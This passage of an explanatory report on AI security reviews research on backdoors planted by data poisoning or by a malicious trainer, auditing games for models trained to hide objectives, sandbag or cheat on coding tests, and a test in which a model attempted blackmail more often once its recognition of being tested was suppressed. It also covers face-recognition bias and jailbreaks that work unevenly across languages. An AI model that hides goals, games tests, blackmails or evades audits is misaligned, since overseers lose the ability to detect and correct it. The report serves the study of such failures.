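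A third detector, from 2021, read network packets bit by bit and scored 0.999 out of 1 on the same dataset. It relied heavily on the time-to-live field, a counter that each router reduces as a packet passes through. In the dataset, harmless traffic came from inside the network and attacks came from outside, so the counter revealed which traffic was malicious. Jacobs and colleagues then ran the detector on traffic from a university campus, using a conventional detection system's alerts to label the attacks. It recognised none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows (attempts to overwhelm a machine with traffic), and its average score fell to 0.28.

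Jacobs and colleagues could study only models whose code and data were public, and they caution that their cases do not represent the field. The cases show that detectors with near-perfect published scores can be useless in other settings, but not how often this happens.

### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

Shortcuts come from carelessness about data. An attacker who plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that ordinary data doesn't contain, so the model behaves well in tests and the attacker can still use the backdoor later.

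Language models are exposed to this threat because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much text an attacker would need. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length the team used. If that assumption were true, bigger models would be harder to poison.

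The team trained models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the bigger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with an extract of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

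The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The number of documents the attacker needed hardly grew with model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, but it is more of a nuisance than a security breach. They also tested a more dangerous backdoor. Using fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, they taught Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Once again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

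The poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one. It still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger. It also generally ignored phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who almost guessed it would see nothing unusual. If the trigger were ten random letters, there would be about 140 trillion possibilities.

Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial model. Developers normally train a language model further after the first stage of training to make it helpful and safe, and the study did not test whether the backdoors would survive this. In one experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. More complicated behaviour might take more documents, and the largest commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters. The results still undermine the idea that a huge quantity of clean data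 is a defence in itself.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

A company that trains a model for someone else has more power than an attacker who can only supply documents. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy tests. The company then sells a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells customers how to alter a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank always approves their applications.

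Goldwasser and colleagues proved two theorems about whether the bank could find out. Let h be an honestly trained model and h′ a backdoored one, and let D be any detection method that runs in feasible time (formally, time that grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such D, the difference

| P(D raises an alarm for h) − P(D raises an alarm for h′) |

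is negligible, which means that it shrinks towards zero faster than one over any power of the problem's size. No feasible method then does noticeably better than guessing.

The first theorem concerns black-box access. It assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If this is true, a malicious trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to the output of any training procedure. Without the trainer's secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. An auditor who can read the parameters can't feasibly find one either, but might notice that the model contains something extra.

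The second theorem covers white-box access, but its conditions are narrower. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The theorem also applies only to random Fourier features, a method that sets the first layer of a small network at random and trains only the next layer. Under these conditions, the bank could inspect every parameter and all the training data and still be unable to tell whether the company had tampered with the model. The company can use the agreed method and data and tamper only with the random numbers.

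Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for one other simple type of network, under a different assumption. They did not prove it for the deep networks in common use, whose developers adjust all the layers after the random start. They left open whether a backdoor hidden from white-box inspection could survive that adjustment. The theorems show that such backdoors are possible, but are not evidence that anyone has used one.

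*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also presents a proof that limits what an attacker can achieve by poisoning alone. Suppose an attacker labels examples according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and ordinary training on them produces a working backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's does. If the rule were too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training would have failed. Experiments on four language models fit this argument, as the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable, and neither did better than chance when it was not.

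The proof assumes the defender has white-box access and labelled examples of triggers, which in practice come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating an attack. It would help a bank that has caught several fraudsters more than a bank deciding whether to buy a model. It also doesn't cover a malicious trainer, who can tamper with the random numbers or write the backdoor directly into the parameters.

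### What ordinary testing would have caught

Ordinary testing on data from a different source would have caught many of these failures without any explanation of the model. The knowledge the tester would need beforehand varies greatly between failures.

| Failure | Test that would reveal it | What the tester must know |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 shortcuts | X-rays from other hospitals | That the other hospitals do not share the shortcut |
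| VPN shortcut | Both kinds of traffic recorded in one format | That the formats differed |
| Heartbleed shortcut | New attacks with small variations | How attackers might vary the attack |
| Time-to-live shortcut | Traffic from another network | Nothing about the shortcut |
| Asthma rule | The same patient record with and without asthma | That asthma needs checking |
| Poisoned language model | A prompt containing the trigger | The trigger |
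| Malicious trainer, black-box access | None that is feasible, if one-way functions exist | The secret key |

The X-ray models and the time-to-live detector are the clearest cases because their performance visibly collapsed on new data. But developers can't tell from a collapse what to fix, and the test can miss a shortcut present in both the original and the new data. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warned that external test data alone may not be enough.

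The asthma rule is different because other hospitals probably treated asthmatics similarly. A doctor with black-box access could have found the rule by changing one entry in a patient's record, but only after thinking to test asthma. To find other rules like it, the doctor would also have had to think of chest pain, pregnancy and everything else that might matter. A trial that withheld intensive care from some asthmatics would have measured their risk without it, but no hospital could ethically run one.

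Testing is least useful against backdoors, so a buyer has to look at where the model came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the buyer could demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure, and supply the random numbers itself. This might work if the buyer knows exactly what training it wants and is only renting computing power. It is much harder if the buyer is also paying for the trainer's expertise, because there is no agreed procedure to check.

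## Can explanations find hidden failures?

People who argue that explainability improves security often cite cases like the asthma rule, in which somebody read an explanation and noticed a fault, but these cases don't show how many faults other readers missed. Researchers can measure this by planting a fault in a model and giving the explanations to people or software that don't know what the fault is. Several groups have done so, first with image classifiers and later with language models. On the whole, explanations have been more useful for checking a suspected fault than for finding an unsuspected one.

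### Why an accurate explanation can miss a backdoor

Suppose the invented-employer backdoor adds 50 points to the bank's loan score. The applicant who scored 16 would score 66 by naming that employer. SHAP would give the employer a share of +50, far more than any other feature, and an analyst who saw this would know something was wrong. For an applicant who does not name the employer, its share would be exactly zero, because neither the application nor the reference record contains the name.

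Both explanations are accurate, but each describes how the model treated one input, so the analyst has to supply an input that triggers the fault. A single explanation can confirm a suspicion about the employer, but an analyst without that suspicion could read thousands of explanations of ordinary applications and see nothing odd.

### Shortcuts planted in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how far this problem affects image classifiers. They trained neural networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. For some networks, they first added a marker to the training pictures of one class. The marker was a hospital's initials, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

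To make sure that a network had really learned the shortcut, they calculated

P(network chooses the marked class once the marker is added | it did not choose that class before)

They called a network faulty if this probability was above 0.85, and sound if it was below 0.1 for every marker and every class.

They then produced saliency maps with four feature attribution methods: the plain gradient and three refinements of it. They scored the similarity between pairs of maps, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the average scores for the hand X-rays, where the marker was the hospital's initials.

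| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a marked X-ray, and an ideal map showing only the initials | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on a marked X-ray, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks, both on an unmarked X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the marker was in the picture, the maps for the faulty network highlighted it, but the maps for the sound network, which ignored the marker, highlighted it nearly as much. For the dog breeds, the plain gradient was misleading, with a higher score for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted marker is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it, even for an analyst who knows where to look. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the four methods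 revealed it reliably.

The bottom row represents an analyst who doesn't know about the marker and has only unmarked pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert such a person, but their numbers are less clear-cut. For three of the methods, the faulty and sound networks produced maps that were only weakly alike, so the fault did affect the maps. An assessor usually has just one model, though, with no sound version to compare it with, and a map of an unmarked X-ray can't highlight the marker.

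*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing how well all types of explanation methods do this, and notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate them. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. Measuring a difference between two models' explanations is a first step, but a bank that has bought one model needs that model's explanations to show what is wrong with it.

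Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation testing, or TCAV, which starts with a concept the analyst suspects the model relies on. The analyst collects examples of the concept, such as stripes, and measures how strongly the model's output depends on it. TCAV identified the initials and the stripes when the analysts tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the saliency maps, but it performed poorly on the blur. If the analysts tested only for medically relevant concepts, the results for faulty and sound networks looked the same.

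Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (would definitely not recommend using it) to 5 (definitely would). Some had received a warning about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, people who saw explanations had some doubts about the faulty models but did not reject them. Their median rating was 3, against 4 from people who saw only the predictions. With the warning, the median fell to 2 among those who used TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other two types of explanation.

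The study covers image classifiers from a few years ago and did not include SHAP or LIME. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar experiment on text classifiers by Bastings and others, in which success varied with the task and the shortcut. An assessor could still use such tools sensibly by first listing the plausible shortcuts and then testing for each, but would need to know the data to make the list.

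### Auditing games with language models

A language model's faults may appear only in certain conversations, so auditors have to choose what to ask as well as how to interpret the answers. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour and another tries to identify it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned in training that the graders gave such recipes higher scores. It had also learned to hide from users that it aimed to exploit these biases.

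Teams with black-box or white-box access then tried to discover the aim, and three of the four succeeded. This is encouraging because the auditors did not know the fault in advance. But four teams are too few to compare tools reliably, and a team cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the aim.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to admit to it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. Each run ended with the agent making ten guesses, and it counted as a success if any of them was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

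With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, using many different openings supplied by a helper model. Two other black-box tools that used a helper model reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

White-box tools added much less. Sheshadri and colleagues had planted some behaviours by training on documents that described them, and others by training on sample conversations. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On the corresponding models that had learned from conversations, the rate hardly changed. Where the training against confession was stronger, white-box tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

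Interpretability tools can help an auditor find hidden behaviour. Some models, for example, expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one such model, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into features that a person can label, it succeeded in 8. The labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about policy. With an activation oracle, a separate model that describes internal activity in words, it succeeded in 14. However, it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools, so an auditor without access to the model's internals could have done just as well.

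In another case, some models gave nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The black-box approach helped the agent discover this, but no white-box tool did. When the agent made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. That gave the agent a clue about the training data, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model.

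The agent often failed even when it had the right evidence. Some models cheated on programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this fault, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It could easily have tested the right hypothesis but did not propose it. Some tools also created false leads. When the team adjusted models' internal states to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

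A better investigator might get more from the same tools. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and it never used the simple version of text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. However, the scoring was generous. A real auditor who reported ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would not be very helpful. Every model in the main comparison also had a planted fault, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report a fault in a sound model.

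In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a human team could not reliably distinguish sound models from models that hid their abilities during tests. Measurements of internal activity helped but also raised false alarms.

### Reading a model's internal states

Several of the white-box tools in AuditBench produced long, noisy output that needed heavy filtering. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a simpler method, the Jacobian lens, which turns an internal state into a short list of words (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

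A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, and for each position in the text, it computes a long list of numbers, written h here, which the later layers use. The Jacobian lens extends the idea of the gradient from the loan example. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much the model's final-layer numbers, at that position and later ones, change when h changes slightly. They averaged these rates over a thousand prompts to get a table J for each layer. They then ranked every word in the model's vocabulary by

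W · norm(J h)

Here norm rescales the numbers, and W is the model's own table for turning its final-layer numbers into a score for each word. The highest-scoring words are those that h tends to make the model write, now or later. Averaging over many prompts shows this general tendency rather than the effect of h in one particular text.

The team tried the lens on the model that Marks and colleagues had built. When asked to multiply 17 by 23, the model gave no sign of its hidden aim, but "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words. Both words also appeared when the model was asked for recipes or about itself. They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim, and an older version of the technique did not find them.

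A second test used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, such as one for a credit card number checker, the lens ranked "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" near the top. For a version of the model without this flaw, it gave words such as "code" and "request".

These results are impressive, but they are closer to confirmation than discovery, because the researchers knew what the faults were when they chose which words to count. An auditor who saw "reward" and "bias" among less interesting words such as "chat" and "assistant" would have a good lead, but would still have to work out that the model was putting chocolate in recipes. In a further test, an AI agent used the lens to investigate six transcripts, but the researchers gave it 18 specific claims to check. It performed about as well as an agent with a more resource-intensive method on four transcripts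 and clearly worse on two. The reference answers came from earlier results with that other method, and may have been wrong.

One experiment did reveal something that ordinary testing had missed. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. By the rule of three from the previous section, a tester could claim with 95% confidence that the blackmail rate was below about 1.7%.

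But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues removed the internal patterns linked to such words and ran the scenario again. The model's reasoning now stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, or 7%. The clean result had depended partly on the model recognising the test. Removing the patterns may have disturbed the model in other ways, so the 7% does not estimate what would happen in real use. It is still a good reason not to extend the 1.7% bound to situations that look real.

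Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. His comments appear alongside those of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. He reproduced the main findings on an openly available model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to be moderately useful to auditors, mostly for generating hypotheses, but he also expects many false positives and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation.

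Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised behaviour might bypass the patterns the lens can read. The lens also works with single words or word fragments, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears in pieces. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says the company has released code for the method, so others can test it on open models. An outside auditor of a commercial model would need the developer to grant white-box access.

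### Do reasoning traces reveal what produced an answer?

A reasoning trace is much easier to read than a model's internal states, if the developer doesn't withhold it. Its value as an explanation depends on its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. A trace can be well argued and reach a correct conclusion without being faithful.

A common test uses hints. Researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the answer changes to B when the hint is present, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention that. The rate is then

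faithfulness = traces that mention the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

If a hint changes 50 answers and 10 of the traces mention it, the rate is 20%.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes another test, in which Lanham and others cut traces short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes. If corrupting the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably did not need that reasoning. A trace can pass this test and fail the hint test, because an answer may depend on every step of a trace that never mentions the hint.

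Studies differ widely on how often models disclose that they used a hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and others that found rates of 1% to 20% in reasoning models, and a study by Young (2026) that found rates of 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 openly available models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. In Young's study, differences in training explained more of the variation than model size did. The two studies used different models and may have used different tests, so their figures don't show that models became more faithful within a year.

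The same model can look faithful or unfaithful depending on the hint. *Lie to Me* reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that its traces acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is worrying for anyone using traces to look for shortcuts, because a shortcut raises a model's score in training and so may resemble a helpful hint.

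A low rate doesn't make traces useless. Suppose a model relies on a shortcut in every answer and mentions it in a fraction r of its traces, independently each time. The chance that at least one of n traces mentions it is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If 20% of traces mention the shortcut, an auditor who reads 14 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. If only 1% do, the auditor needs 299, which is feasible with software to read them. The calculation fails if training has taught the model to leave the shortcut out, because the omissions are then systematic. It also doesn't help detect a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the auditor's questions.

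Training can unintentionally make reasoning traces less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 result that reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor through its reasoning traces than GPT-5.6. A trace with no suspicious text is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound, but if the model plainly states that it took a shortcut, that is worth following up.

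### Do explanations help security analysts?

Many organisations have a security operations centre, where analysts decide which alerts from automated detectors to investigate. An explanation might help an analyst notice that an alert is wrong, but it might also just make the analyst more confident in whatever the detector reported.

Good evidence on whether explanations reveal hidden failures is hard to find. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few experiments have tested how different signals of trustworthiness affect analysts' decisions, especially when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other. This is normal in security, where missing an intrusion is usually much worse than checking a false alarm. The paper also notes that designers often assume it is enough to show analysts a model's output or an explanation.

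Some studies measure decisions and trust separately. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes one with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives, four with each of four styles of explanation. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand. The researchers recorded accuracy, time, mental effort and trust.

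The design is sensible, but the study is small. The 12 analysts made 48 decisions in total with each style. If they were right about 75% of the time and the decisions were independent, accuracy would have to differ between two styles by about 17 percentage points for the difference to be clearly more than chance. A smaller benefit could still be valuable in a centre that handles thousands of alerts a day.

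*ContextBuddy* (2025) tests an assistant that selects the most relevant information about each alert. Its user study measures accuracy separately from confidence and trust, and compares people who see only the selected information with people who see everything. The participants were not experts, and the researchers left experiments with working analysts for later. The results may not carry over to experienced analysts, who may already know which information to ignore.

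Even a helpful explanation may not improve accuracy if the detector is already good. Suppose the detector is right on a share a of alerts, and that analysts either accept its verdict or reverse it. Let c be the share of its wrong verdicts that they reverse, and o the share of its right ones. Their final accuracy is

a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

Analysts who review a detector's verdicts improve on its accuracy only if they reverse more wrong verdicts than right ones. If the detector is right 90% of the time, they must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one. If explanations lead them to reverse half of the wrong verdicts but also 6% of the right ones, accuracy falls from 90% to 89.6%. Whether the review is still worthwhile depends on how many of the corrected mistakes were missed intrusions.

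## When is unequal treatment of groups a security weakness?

By the test proposed earlier, bias is a security weakness if an attacker could use it to defeat confidentiality, integrity or availability. The test is easiest to apply to face recognition, because the false match rate within each group measures both the unfairness and the weakness. The attacker's gain is harder to measure with language models, privacy attacks and poisoned training data.

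### False matches in face recognition

NIST ran a large early test of these gaps, trying 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*). The photographs came from US police, visa, immigration and border records.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false matches were most common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. Women's false match rates were two to five times as high as men's. A few very accurate search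 algorithms showed no gaps between groups that NIST could detect.

Grother and colleagues explain that the larger gap, the one in false matches, is also the more serious one for security. When a system checks a claimed identity, a false match lets in an impostor, while a false non-match inconveniences a rightful user, who can usually try again.

They also warn that some tests hide the gap. A working system normally applies one threshold to everybody, but many academic studies compared groups' false non-match rates after setting the same false match rate for each group. That effectively gives each group its own threshold and removes any difference in false matches. Testers can also underestimate the risk by pairing people at random. In a study for the US Department of Homeland Security that Grother and colleagues cite, pairing people of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as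 many false matches as random pairing. The rate for similar people is the relevant one because impostors are unlikely to use the passport of someone of the opposite sex and twice their age.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* measures false matches by comparing pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets one threshold per algorithm so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, then reports the lowest and highest rates among groups from five regions, five age ranges and both sexes. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, and NIST suggests that one cause is a shortage of some groups in the training data. Better cameras would therefore not remove the gap between groups, although they can reduce false non-matches.

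The 2019 figures do not describe today's best products. Grother's slides, with results up to 2026, show broad gains in accuracy and list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. But their chart tracks false rejections at a fixed overall false match rate, so it cannot show whether the gaps in false matches have closed.

### An impostor with 100 tries

Suppose the bank's face check uses one threshold for all customers. At this threshold, the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within group A and 1 in 1,000 within group B, and group B makes up 10% of customers. If f is the false match rate and the tries are independent, an impostor who makes n tries succeeds at least once with probability

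1 − (1 − f)^n

The average false match rate is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109, or about 1 in 9,200.

| | False match rate | Chance of success in 100 tries | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | about 69,300 |
| Group B | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | about 690 |
| Average | about 1 in 9,200 | 1.1% | about 6,400 |

The average makes customers in group A look about 11 times less safe than they are, and customers in group B about nine times safer.

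The assumption of independence matters because an impostor who holds up the same face to the same passport photograph 100 times is mostly repeating one comparison. The bank can also lock the account after three failures. A criminal with 100 stolen passports can make one attempt on each account and never trigger the lock. The bank would have to look for one face, or one device, that appears across many accounts to notice this.

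The choice of summary statistic can also conceal the gap. NIST reports several, and they differ widely for the same two rates. The worst rate is 100 times the best. It is 10 times the geometric mean (the square root of the two rates' product), which is 1 in 10,000. It is only about twice the ordinary mean, which is about 1 in 2,000 if each group counts equally. With two groups, this last ratio can never exceed 2, however unequal the groups are, so if a bank quoted only this figure, it would be accurate but readers would not recognise the hundredfold gap.

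Small trials can't show that group B's false match rate is low enough either. By the rule of three, the bank would need 300,000 independent comparisons within group B, without a single false match, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* describes a test of a selfie check on 148 volunteers, which included impostor attempts and found consistent performance across Māori and non-Māori users. Comparing every volunteer with every other would yield 10,878 pairs, and finding no false matches among them would only put the false match rate below about 1 in 3,600, even before splitting the pairs by group. A trial of this size can show that rightful users in different groups have a similar experience, but it is weak evidence about how often the check would accept impostors.

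The bank could raise the threshold until group B's rate reached 1 in 100,000, but it would then reject more rightful customers in both groups. Grother and colleagues list this as a possible remedy, along with using more varied training data and adding iris scans. They discuss and reject setting a separate threshold for each user.

### Police searches of custody photographs

The most complete recent figures by group come from British policing. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds around 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns a list of similar faces.

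In December 2025, the government published *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a report by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. It covers tests of the algorithm then in use, made by Cognitec. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers, with equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups, in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. It measured the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database. It also measured the false positive rate, which is the share of searches for people not in the database that still returned somebody above the threshold.

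| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black subjects was nearly 140 times the rate for White subjects. That ratio is very imprecise because the White rate of 0.04% has an equally large standard error. It is much more certain that a gap exists, since chance would produce one this large less than once in a thousand times. At 0.70, the ratio was only about 4, although the difference in percentage points was far bigger. Any single ratio quoted for this algorithm therefore needs to be reported with its threshold.

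The real database is also about 100 times the size of the test database. If software compares a picture with each photograph separately, every comparison adds to the chance of a false match, just as each of the impostor's tries does. At a false match rate of 1 in 10 million per comparison, the chance of at least one false match is 1.8% for 180,000 photographs and 85% for 19 million. Some search algorithms avoid this increase, so only a full-scale test could show how often false matches occur in practice.

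These false positives differ from those in the bank's face check because nobody is trying to get in. The laboratory points out that they harm people whose photographs are already in the database, because an innocent person on the list may become a suspect. It estimated who those people would be if the searches followed the pattern of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the wrong first-place candidates but about 1% of the arrests it counted. The estimate assumes that the database is balanced between the groups, which is unlikely to be true of the real one.

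In a police search, the security failure is a missed match, because it helps a wanted person. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test but caused more misses, and some groups were affected more than others. The software then found the right person in 99% of searches for Asian men and 83% of searches for Black men. A stricter threshold can therefore remove a difference between groups in false positives while creating one in missed matches. It would be far-fetched for criminals to exploit this, since they would have to choose accomplices by ethnicity.

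The Home Office says that the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches at the setting the police use. In the laboratory's test, the software needed a threshold of about 0.80 or lower to reach that rate, and gaps in false positives between groups appear at those thresholds. The Home Office relies on trained operators and investigating officers, who must review every match, to keep the bias out of investigations, but the laboratory did not test this review. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that officials had known of the bias for over a year, and that police forces successfully opposed a measure to address it because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem only about a week before publication, which its *Statement on the National Physical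 Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls disappointing.

Part of the problem was old software. Cognitec said in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that upgrades since the tested version had greatly reduced bias. The government has chosen a different supplier, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981. Some gaps between groups returned at much stricter or looser settings. The result is impressive, but the volunteers included only 60 Black women. Even if the software confused none of them with someone else, the rule of three means it could still confuse up to 5% of Black women with other people. The Home Office plans to use these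 tests and other evidence to recommend settings, and to monitor the service in use.

Thresholds do not carry over from one product to another. Essex Police promised to run its live face recognition at "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from tests of another company's algorithm. The two algorithms use different scales. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has since evaluated the Essex product, made by Corsight, on the same set of volunteers.

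### Safeguards that depend on the language

Developers may train language models less thoroughly to refuse dangerous requests in some languages than in others. If so, speakers of the neglected languages get a less safe product. Attackers can also exploit the gap with a translation tool, which is easier than changing their face to exploit a weak spot in a face check. Against an attacker, a model's safeguards are therefore only about as strong as they are in its least protected language, even if almost nobody uses that language for ordinary purposes.

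In the newest measurements, language alone does not predict the direction of the gap. Knight, Brandifino and Fenkell (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, tested leading models and models optimised for Korean on requests about national security and public safety. They varied both the language and the geopolitical setting, because translation alone keeps the original scenario and so can't separate their effects. Panels of language models graded the answers against yes-or-no criteria that experts wrote for each request.

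Korean versions showed a "consistent suppression effect", apparently meaning fewer harmful answers than in English. In some models, moving the scenario to Korea offset part of this reduction. Knight and colleagues then removed the jailbreak wrappers, the text around a request that tries to get past a model's safeguards. A small reduction remained for closed models, but the effect reversed for open ones. They conclude that part of the apparent safety in Korean may come from jailbreaks working less well outside the language they were designed for.

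That explanation should worry an assessor who tests a model with attacks translated from English. The model's safeguards may appear to work only because the attacks are clumsy, and an attacker fluent in Korean would write better ones. Korean also has a large amount of text online, so the results are weak evidence about languages with much less.

To measure unnecessary refusals, Knight and colleagues paired each dangerous request with a harmless one on a similar subject. Unnecessary refusals affect fairness as well as usefulness. A model that refused every question in Korean would block every dangerous request in that language, but it would also deny service to Korean speakers, much as a face check does to the rightful customers it rejects.

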